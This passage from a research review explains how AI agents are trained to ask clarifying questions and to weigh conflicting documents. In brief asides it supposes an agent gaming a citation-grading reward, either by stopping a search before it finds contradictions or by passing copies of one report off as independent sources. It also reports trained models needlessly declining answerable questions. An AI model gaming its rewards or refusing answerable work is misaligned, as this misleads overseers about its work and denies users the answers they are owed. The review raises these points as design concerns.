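The final reward is the average of the four scores. The checks run in this order, and a set of questions that fails one gets no reward. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer. If the report says the build failed with exit code 1, a model could otherwise earn the answerability reward by asking for the exit code.

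The relevance reward takes less computation than rewarding successful repairs directly, which would have been simpler but would have required a full run of the coding agent, with up to 30 steps, for each set of questions. The researchers removed different kinds of information from reports, which lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%, and estimated how much each kind contributed. Error messages and similar details got the highest weight, 0.34, and external references the lowest, 0.065.

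These weights are rough because the confidence intervals overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about what real reports leave out. In its table, 65% of unclear reports lack error information and 33% lack the expected behaviour, but in its text the two figures are swapped. The researchers argue that the relevance reward is needed because the most commonly missing information isn't the most useful. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing and the most useful, so their main example doesn't support that argument.

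They tested the trained model on 250 incomplete reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of code-repair tasks from different projects.

| Who asks the questions | Reports resolved | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B, all four rewards | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
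| Qwen3 8B, no answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B, no relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

The small model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It succeeded on three more reports, which is too small a difference to be meaningful, but asking two fewer questions per report saves the user real effort. Vijayvargiya and colleagues emphasise that the agent reached 88% of the success rate it achieves when given full reports. Since it reached 54% of that rate without asking any questions, a better measure is that the answers recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information.

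Given a report of stray spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked the user whether the spaces were explicit in the generated file or added by the typesetting program, a question few people could answer. The trained model asked for a screenshot, a short example and the software versions. However, it was worse than GPT-5 at identifying gaps that only someone who understood the code would see.

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning alone raised success by less than two points. It is less clear why the answerability reward mattered so much. Without it, success was barely higher than with no questions, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and harm its performance. But GPT-5 Nano's questions raised success by seven points, even though there were twice as many of them and they were just as rarely answerable. The questions must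 have differed in some other way, or the result was partly due to chance.

Even the fully trained model got a useful answer to only about one question in three. That figure may be too low for real users, because a question is counted as unanswerable whenever the full report lacks the answer, even if the person who wrote the report would know it. All 250 reports were incomplete, so the results can't show whether the model would ask no questions about a complete report. In one case it sensibly asked nothing, while GPT-5 Nano asked only redundant questions and GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones, but one case is weak evidence of how it would treat complete reports.

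### Paying for the right question at the right time

CIGAsk, the training method of Li and colleagues, addresses needless questions directly. Its training data includes both clear and ambiguous queries, each with a label, and it adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first depends on whether the model asked:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous query** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
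| **Clear query** | −0.3 | 0 |

The training compares several attempts at the same query, so what matters is the difference within each row. Asking is worth 0.6 points more than not asking when the query is ambiguous, and 0.3 points less when it is clear. Suppose the model thinks a query has probability $a$ of being ambiguous. By this reward alone, it should ask when

$$0.6\,a > 0.3\,(1-a), \quad \text{that is, when } a > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

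The one-third threshold is approximate because the training also rescales rewards, but the scheme clearly favours asking. If the model also earned 0.3 for not asking when a query is clear, the threshold would be one half.

The second reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the reply. The information gain is

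$$\text{IG} = \ln P(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \ln P(y^* \mid \text{without reply}),$$

and the model receives 0.3 times this amount, within set limits.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wants a figure from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019 but doesn't say which year. The correct answer is 73,260, the figure for 2019. Suppose the frozen copy gives this answer a probability of 40% before the reply. If the model asks which period the user means and learns that it is 2019, the probability might rise to 90%. The reward for the question is then

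$$0.3 \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.4} \approx 0.24.$$

If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user just repeats the query, the probability stays at 40% and the question gets no credit.

The copy has to be frozen because otherwise the standard shifts as the model learns. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions during training, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% when the frozen copy did the scoring.

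The next table shows what each reward contributed for a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. F1 measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct one.

| Training | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.581 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
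| Plus information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus reward for when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Plus both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The model seldom asked questions when it was rewarded only for the final answer, even though that reward already favours useful questions when a simulated user replies. After fine-tuning, it had never asked, although the examples included clarifying questions, so probably few attempts contained a question that could improve the answer and earn the reward.

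The model still asks too many questions for a dataset like PACIFIC, where only 16% of the queries are ambiguous. In 1,000 queries with that mix, it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be needless. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much of a burden a question is. A manager would probably tolerate needless questions before an agent sends money, but not before it formats a table.

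### Training on the value of an answer

A reply can be informative without changing what the agent should do, like the look-alike facts in Ask2Decide. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a question's value by running the task with and without the question.

From the same point in a conversation, the agent continues several times without a prescribed question and several times after asking one. The estimated value of asking about $z$ is the difference between the average scores:

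$$\hat g(z) = \bar U_{\text{ask } z} - \bar U_{\text{proceed}}.$$

Suppose the agent preparing the sales report scores 1 and 0 when it proceeds, an average of 0.5, and 1 and 1 when it first asks who "the team" is, an average of 1. The question is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent later learns to find the names in the policy folder, it will score 1 whether or not it asks this question, and the question will be worth 0. The agent may also ask its own questions when it proceeds, so the estimate covers only what the prescribed question adds.

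The method normally uses five continuations: two that proceed without asking, two that ask the most promising question and one that asks a different question. A single estimate of a question's value from so few runs is very noisy, but a small additional model, the controller, learns to predict that value from many such estimates. The agent learns from the same runs how to use the answers. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

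Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way and compared it with 13 other prompting and training methods on ten sets of tasks. It had the highest average score on all ten. When they guided the training by how much an answer revealed instead of how much it helped, success on airline customer-service tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

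On IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions, the trained agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague ones. Its overall judgement accuracy was 83.95%, which also counts whether it went ahead on clear instructions. The first number alone would reward an agent that always asks, and the second can hide one that asks needlessly. Together with the share $v$ of instructions that are vague, they reveal the share $f$ of clear instructions on which the agent asked anyway:

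$$0.8395 = 0.856\,v + (1-v)(1-f).$$

Huang and colleagues don't report $f$, but the formula gives it for any $v$:

| Share of instructions that are vague | Needless questions on clear ones | Accuracy of an agent that always asks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 80% | 23% | 80% |
| 90% | 31% | 90% |

If nine in ten test instructions were vague, an agent that always asked would beat CLEAT on judgement accuracy. A developer therefore needs to know how often an agent asks when instructions are vague, how often it asks when they are clear, and what share of the test instructions are vague.

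Neither number measures the quality of the questions. On IN3, the trained agent recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, up from 54.3% before training. On AskMind, a set of problems with missing information, it answered 48.4% correctly but settled every missing point in only 34.9%, so it must have answered some correctly without all the information.

### Training the agent that gives the instructions

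Agents also give each other unclear requests. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator model divides a task among other agents and chooses the information and tools each one gets. An agent that is missing something can pause and ask the orchestrator for it. The researchers use these requests to teach the orchestrator to give better instructions from the start.

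In one example, the orchestrator asked an agent to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate and save some flats there, but didn't pass on the rates it had already looked up. The agent collected the remaining rates, realised it needed the others to make the comparison, and asked for them. A model then reviewed the exchange, attributed the problem to the original instruction, and wrote a hint to include the earlier results. In training, the orchestrator learns to make the decisions it would have made with the hint. The orchestrator isn't blamed for problems caused by the user changing the task.

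Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator on expert decisions from Gaia2 training scenarios, then trained it further on hints and successful runs. They report success in four of Gaia2's categories:

| Stage | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.3% | 65.6% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 29.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 45.3% | 75.0% | 34.4% | 20.6% | 43.8% |
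| After training on hints and successful runs | 43.8% | 84.4% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 49.2% |
| After training on successful runs only | 46.9% | 84.4% | 29.7% | 23.4% | 46.1% |

Ambiguity isn't one of the four categories, so the study can't show that this training helps with unclear requests from users. The hints seem to have helped most when conditions changed or deadlines were short. Without them, the average still rose, but adaptability ended up lower than after fine-tuning, so developers should check each category as well as the average.

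These differences are small. The scores are consistent with a test of 32 scenarios per category. If that is the test's size, the drop in execution after fine-tuning is less than one scenario and the gain in adaptability is one. The improvement from the untrained orchestrator to the final one is much larger and appears in all four categories.

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

Developers would like an agent that has learned to ask clarifying questions about bug reports to ask sensible ones about sales reports too. The next table includes one test of this kind of transfer, using ClearVQA, a dataset the model hadn't trained on that contains a different kind of ambiguous question about images. The rates for Cao and colleagues were calculated from their published precision and recall.

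| Trained model | Test | Asks when it should | Asks when it needn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 3B | PACIFIC | 54% | 18% |
| Li and colleagues, 7B | PACIFIC | 87% | 26% |
| Cao and colleagues, 7B | Their own questions | 83% | 43% |
| Cao and colleagues, 7B | ClearVQA | 81% | 75% |

The model's ability to choose what to ask seems to have carried over to ClearVQA better than its ability to decide when to ask. It could hardly tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it had learned to ask better clarifying questions, and the accuracy of its final answers rose from 8% to 35%. If it had always decided correctly when to ask, accuracy would have reached 42%.

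Li and colleagues say their method transfers between datasets, but they retrained the model on each one, so only the method transferred. They did test the model trained on PACIFIC on two sets of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, NQ Open. They take this as a sign that it doesn't ask too much. But NQ Open consists of real Google queries, and Min and colleagues found that over half of a sample of such queries were ambiguous. By that standard, the model may well have asked too little.

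The best evidence for transfer comes from Huang and colleagues, who left two of their interactive settings out of training. In one, where the agent must uncover details of what a user wants, its score rose from 185.5 to 209.2. In the other, a guessing game similar to twenty questions, its success rate rose from 49.1% to 57.7%. Both settings come from the same collection as two of the training settings, so these gains show transfer to new tasks but not to a very different kind of work.

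All the trained models in these studies have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The results don't suggest that the benefit disappears in larger models. CLEAT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AskMind by 4.6 points, about half the gain of the 4-billion-parameter model, but on requests with false premises the larger model gained more (5.7 points against 4.0). These sizes are too close to predict what the same data would do for a leading commercial model, which may already ask well. The newest models score highly on HiL-Bench, but it isn't possible to tell from the scores what training data produced them.

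Simulated users are a more serious limitation. Huang and colleagues used the same model to play the user in training and testing and to judge some of the results, so the agent may have learned partly how to get answers from that particular model. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took the user's answers directly from the full bug report. In both cases, a well-chosen question usually gets the right answer, whereas real people's replies in Ask2Decide often left out the fact the agent needed. Training an agent only with cooperative users does little to teach it to follow up on such replies.

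Cao and colleagues' simulated user has the opposite fault. It sees the image but not the missing fact, so it makes up a plausible reply. If it says a photo was taken in Canada when the answer key is based on Australia, the grader marks the model's answer wrong even though the model asked a good question. This could partly explain why the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 45% of their questions correctly even with perfect decisions about when to ask.

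Most of the training also doesn't teach agents to look for a missing fact before asking about it, which they should usually do. The models that learned from photographs and financial tables had nowhere to look, and the one that learned from bug reports had to ask before the coding agent opened the project. A model trained this way might ask the manager, "Who approves the report?" when the policy folder names the person. CLEAT can correct this where the agent has tools, because it compares asking with proceeding, and asking gains nothing if the agent finds the answer itself. A developer using the simpler recipe could add a fourth kind of example, in which the request lacks a fact, a file contains it, and the right response is to open the file.

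These studies show little sign that learning to ask damages other abilities, though few of them tested many. Li and colleagues' model did slightly better than the original when made to answer general-knowledge questions directly. CLEAT improved results both when information was missing and when the user's premise was false. None of the studies tested whether learning to ask about missing information makes an agent better or worse at choosing between two files that disagree.

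## What training data teaches agents to weigh conflicting sources?

The simplest way to train an agent to choose between two files that disagree is to reward it for a correct final answer. This reward ignores how the agent uses its sources. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to one question, all of which give the correct year, 1945, and receive the full reward of 1. The first answer cites two independent sources. The second cites three pages that repeat a single source, the third ignores a page that contradicts the answer, and the fourth cites a contradicting page as if it agreed.

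Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, a common method adjusts the model in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation of } r}.$$

When every attempt at a question earns a reward of 1, each reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing about which attempt used its sources well. Rewarding correct answers still teaches some care, because an agent that ignores conflicts will sometimes be wrong. But suppose the first source the agent opens is right 90% of the time and a careful comparison is right 95% of the time. Being careful then earns only 0.05 more on average, which is a weak incentive to do the extra work.

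The 256 correct answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao show how much this reward can miss. Of the 144 answers that rested on independent sources, 54 were to questions on which the retrieved documents conflicted. The assistant ignored the conflict in 32 of these, mentioned it but handled it badly in 17, and handled it properly in 5.

### Scoring how an answer uses its sources

Zhao and colleagues test for such failures with a sequence of checks they call cross-source evidence grounding (CSEG). A judge model receives the question, the answer with its citations, and the retrieved documents, each labeled with its publisher, date and level of authority. The judge applies the checks in order and stops at the first one the answer fails, and that check determines the score.

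| Score | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has no citation to a relevant document |
| 2 | Only one cited source supports it |
| 3 | Several cited sources support it, but all have the same origin |
| 4 | The documents conflict and the answer ignores this |
| 5 | The answer misstates what agreeing sources establish, or mentions a conflict without saying which source claims what |
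| 6 | The answer settles a conflict badly, for example by preferring an outdated source |
| 7 | The answer passes every check that applies |

An answer can earn a 7 without choosing a side if it explains that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter and says what is missing. The judge never sees the correct answer, so a high score means the answer handled these documents well, even if they are all wrong.

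The order of the checks creates a problem for the sales report. Only finance's spreadsheet supports €412,000, so an agent that cites it, explains the €438,000 figure and gives a good reason for its choice would score 2, while an answer citing three news sites that repeat one press release would score 3. A developer whose agents often rely on a single official record would need to change the second check.

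### Building examples of each failure

Ordinary runs contain too few well-developed conflicts to train a judge. Zhao and colleagues collected answers from Qwen3-8B and obtained 2,636 examples for the first check but only 72 for the check on attributing a conflict to its sources.

They therefore chose each failure first and then built an example of it. To create an answer that ignored a conflict, they took a real question and its search results, identified the main claim, added a document contradicting it if there wasn't one already, and rewrote the answer to ignore the disagreement. They used the same method to produce the other failures and fully successful answers. This gave them 4,607 answers, which they split into 17,477 training examples, one for each check the judge had to make.

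Added documents can reveal the intended score. In an early version, a rule based on date format, clean text and length identified 90.5% of them with no false alarms, so a model could have learned to recognise added documents instead of conflicts. The researchers then matched the added documents to the format of the real ones, inserted them at random positions, and added the same number to every set, after which the rule identified none of them. They also found that about 81% of the early answers meant to score 6 used emphatic language, so they required neutral wording to keep the judge from learning to penalise tone.

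They tested judges on another 1,160 examples made the same way. A judge that always gave a score of 5 would be right 22% of the time.

| Judge | Correct scores | Tokens per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 86.6% | 13,437 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.0% | 6,939 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 59.6% | 1,238 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.3% | 3,725 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 83.9% | 2,105 |

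The untrained judges are all general-purpose models, so the comparison doesn't show how existing reward models would do. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 53% to 42% when it used six times as many tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning, using only examples where the larger model's verdict was correct, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 54.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts then raised it to 83.9%, compared with 73.5% for reinforcement learning alone. Doubling the model's size made no difference.

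Training on constructed examples also beat training on the same number of ordinary ones, by 12.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20.2 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Some of this advantage may be because the test examples were constructed in the same way.

### What the reward taught an answering model

Zhao and colleagues then used the trained judge to reward Qwen3-8B for its answers. The documents were fixed, and the model only wrote the final answer. Its average score on 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

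The distribution of scores shows which checks improved. Each percentage below covers only the answers that had passed all the earlier checks.

| Check | Passed before training | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim has a relevant citation | 64% | 96% |
| At least two cited sources support it | 87% | 99% |
| The sources have independent origins | 57% | 65% |
| The answer recognises any conflict | 61% | 65% |
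| It presents the agreement or conflict properly | 46% | 40% |

The model mainly learned to cite more sources. The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. After training, the later groups also include answers that would previously have failed an earlier check, and these may be answers to harder questions. Twice as many answers passed every check (50 instead of 25), but the number that ignored a conflict also rose, from 63 to 110. These results are good evidence that the reward improves citation, but weak evidence that it teaches a model to weigh conflicting sources.

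A model could also raise its score by presenting copies of one report as independent confirmation. The researchers describe a check for this but give no result. They don't claim that the answers became more accurate, and they recommend combining the reward with a correctness check. They used the judge only for training, so it is unknown whether picking the highest-scoring of several answers would help.

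### Assessing each document before answering

The CSEG reward scores a finished answer and leaves the model to work out how to improve it. *From Evidence to Judgment* instead shows the model the reasoning it should produce, in three stages. The model first labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one, or being irrelevant, and notes the document's key fact and source quality. It then classifies the conflict as one of the five kinds that Cattan and colleagues distinguish. Finally, it writes an answer with citations or says that the evidence is insufficient.

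For the sales report, the model would note €412,000 in invoices from one spreadsheet and €438,000 in orders from the other. It would then classify the figures as compatible parts of the answer and explain what each one measures.

The dataset has 943 examples, including 81 for validation. Of these, 343 have no conflict, 286 involve partial answers, 158 involve differing opinions or findings, 136 involve outdated information and only 20 involve misinformation. In 294 examples, the documents don't support an answer and the model should decline. A panel of language models wrote the labels, and two people reviewed the type of conflict assigned to each example. At least one reviewer disagreed with the panel on 171 examples, but the dataset keeps the original labels, so some of what models learn from it is debatable.

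The researchers fine-tuned four models and tested them on 736 new questions, with instructions of 1,965, 195 or 40 words. Refusal F1 combines the share of necessary refusals a model made with the share of its refusals that were necessary. The table shows each model before and after training.

| Model | Refusal F1, long instructions | Gives the true answer, long instructions | Gives the true answer, 40 words |
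|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.911 | 56% → 69% | 76% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.367 → 0.905 | 73% → 75% | 77% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 → 0.926 | 63% → 73% | 71% → 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.352 → 0.826 | 56% → 64% | 70% → 63% |

After training, the models were much better at recognising when they couldn't answer. They gave the true answer more often in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and instructions, and with 40-word instructions, three of the four models gave it less often. The results for true answers matter more to a manager with two conflicting sales totals.

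With the shortest instructions, the share of claims backed by a suitable citation rose from 3–11% to 79–86%. Those instructions don't ask for citations, so the increase probably mostly reflects the habit of adding them. Among answerable questions that the models had answered, the possible ranges before and after training overlapped in half of the 12 combinations.

The paper doesn't break these results down by kind of conflict. Its judges agreed moderately with people overall on whether a response suited the conflict (a kappa of 0.41), but their agreement was close to chance for misinformation (0.15). We would therefore learn little from even a breakdown about misinformation, the kind of conflict that matters most in DRNoise.

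To test whether the written reasoning helped, the researchers trained two of the models on the same examples with only the final answers. With 40-word instructions, these models wrongly declined about 9% of answerable questions, compared with about 3% for the models trained on reasoning. The models trained on reasoning also gave the true answer more often, by 1.7 points for Llama and 7.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. But these models had also practised labelling documents and conflicts separately, which may have helped more than writing the full reasoning before each answer. Their responses were about ten times as long.

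Another experiment gave the trained models correct information for one stage at a time. Telling them the kind of conflict improved the fit of their responses by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving them correct notes on each document improved the support for their claims by 0.047. Naming the conflict had helped Gemini 2.5 Flash far more in the experiment by Cattan and colleagues, but the trained models had already learned the categories. Their larger remaining problem seems to be reading the individual documents correctly.

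### Training in stages and modelling conflict explicitly

Labelling every document takes a lot of work. Conflict-aware RAG, a multi-stage training method that Wu, Wang and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026, takes its signal from the model itself. *From Evidence to Judgment* says the method derives a measure of conflict from the probabilities the model assigns while generating text. It uses this measure to select training examples and to build preference pairs, each with a better and a worse response. This could focus training on conflicts the model handles poorly. But the probabilities are an imperfect sign of conflict, since a model may also be uncertain because a question is obscure, or be confidently wrong, as agents often are in DRNoise.

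Another approach leaves the answering model unchanged and calculates the conflict outside it. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, do this without training any model, although the paper's subtitle refers to "evidential deep learning". They prompt a small model to score how strongly each document supports each candidate answer. If there are $M$ candidates and a document provides evidence $e_j$ for candidate $j$, its belief in that candidate and its remaining uncertainty are

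$$b_j = \frac{e_j}{\sum_k e_k + M}, \qquad u = \frac{M}{\sum_k e_k + M}.$$

Suppose each spreadsheet provides 8 units of evidence for its own total and none for the other. Each then has a belief of 8/10 = 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict $K$ is the sum of the products of beliefs in different answers, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The combined uncertainty is

$$U = u_1 u_2 + \lambda K = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.64 \approx 0.42.$$

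The system answers directly if $U$ is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if $U$ is between 0.35 and 0.65, and otherwise declines to answer. Here it would report both totals. The method fits only three numbers, the two thresholds and the weight $\lambda = 0.6$, which the researchers chose using validation data.

The calculation treats every document as separate evidence. If the folder also held a copy of finance's spreadsheet, $U$ would fall to 0.22, and the system would give €412,000 without mentioning the other total. To prevent this, a check on where documents come from, like the one in CSEG, would have to remove the copy before the calculation.

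On questions with unreliable or contradictory documents, 34.8% of the method's answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an older method that checks whether the retrieved documents are good enough. The method also acknowledged conflicts properly more often (51.2% of cases against 35.2%). It declined or gave no definite answer more often too (39.2% against 25.1%), which may explain part of the improvement. But a separate factuality score rose from 38.5 to 47.1, so answering less often probably doesn't explain all of it. Answers can score well on the conflict measure by describing a disagreement without committing to one side, so an agent that correctly discarded an outdated spreadsheet could score badly.

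Some methods train only a small component. *ConflictRAG* (2026) uses a classifier to decide whether two documents conflict and whether they differ on facts, time or opinion. The classifier handles 73% of pairs, and a language model handles the rest. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the answering model signals about whether a document is relevant, whether it is factually consistent and whether the model could answer from memory. This lowered by 29.3 percentage points the share of cases in which misleading text overrode the model's knowledge. *Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to draw on what it already knows when it reads the documents. Neither method's use of memory would help much with the wholesaler's internal figures, which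 the model has never seen.

### When the agent chooses what to read

The main experiments with CSEG, three-stage reasoning and EvidentialRAG all give the model documents it didn't retrieve itself. An agent also has to decide what to search for and when it has enough evidence. In *EchoSpec*, when a false claim was repeated eight times, Qwen2.5-7B had more trouble finding the true passage than using it. Training on fixed documents directly teaches a model only how to use the passage.

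Training on fixed documents might improve searching indirectly, because an agent that notices all its sources have one origin has a reason to look for another. But the CSEG reward could make searching worse if a developer used it to train searching. The judge considers only the documents the agent retrieved, so an agent that stopped before finding a contradiction could earn a 7 without having to attribute or resolve a conflict. A correctness reward would counter this only when stopping early led to a wrong answer. A developer could instead have the judge compare the answer with a fixed collection that includes documents the agent didn't open.

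### Doubting true sources and meeting new conflicts

None of these studies directly tests whether training makes a model reject true documents it previously accepted. *From Evidence to Judgment* provides the closest evidence. With 40-word instructions, untrained models declined at most 0.4% of the answerable questions based on web searches, while trained models declined 2.8% to 7.7%. The trained models tended to decline when fewer of the documents fully supported an answer. Across all instructions and answerable questions, 12% to 20% of the documents did so when these models declined, compared with 41% to 43% when they answered.

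Needless refusals could explain all of Mistral-7B's seven-point drop in true answers with the short instructions, but at most about half of Qwen2.5-7B's. Chance, hedging, or choosing the wrong source may explain the rest of Qwen's drop.

Both datasets include some protection against excessive doubt. More than a third of the examples in the reasoning dataset contain no conflict, and an answer in CSEG scores 5 if it adds unnecessary uncertainty when its sources agree. To test whether this is enough, a developer could take questions the model answers correctly and add a true document in one version and a false one in another. If training makes the model ignore both documents, it has become more suspicious but no better at judging sources. The true document should sometimes be a newer page that contradicts several outdated ones, because a model that has learned to follow the majority would reject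 it.

There is also no test on a kind of conflict that was absent from training. The reasoning benchmark uses new questions, but all five of its kinds of conflict also appear in the training data. The CSEG judge likewise trained on every type of failure in its benchmark. To test transfer, a developer could train on four kinds of conflict and test on the fifth. If the fifth were outdated information, the benchmark's 158 cases would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Misinformation has only 37 cases, so the margin would be about 16 points, too wide to detect a modest improvement.
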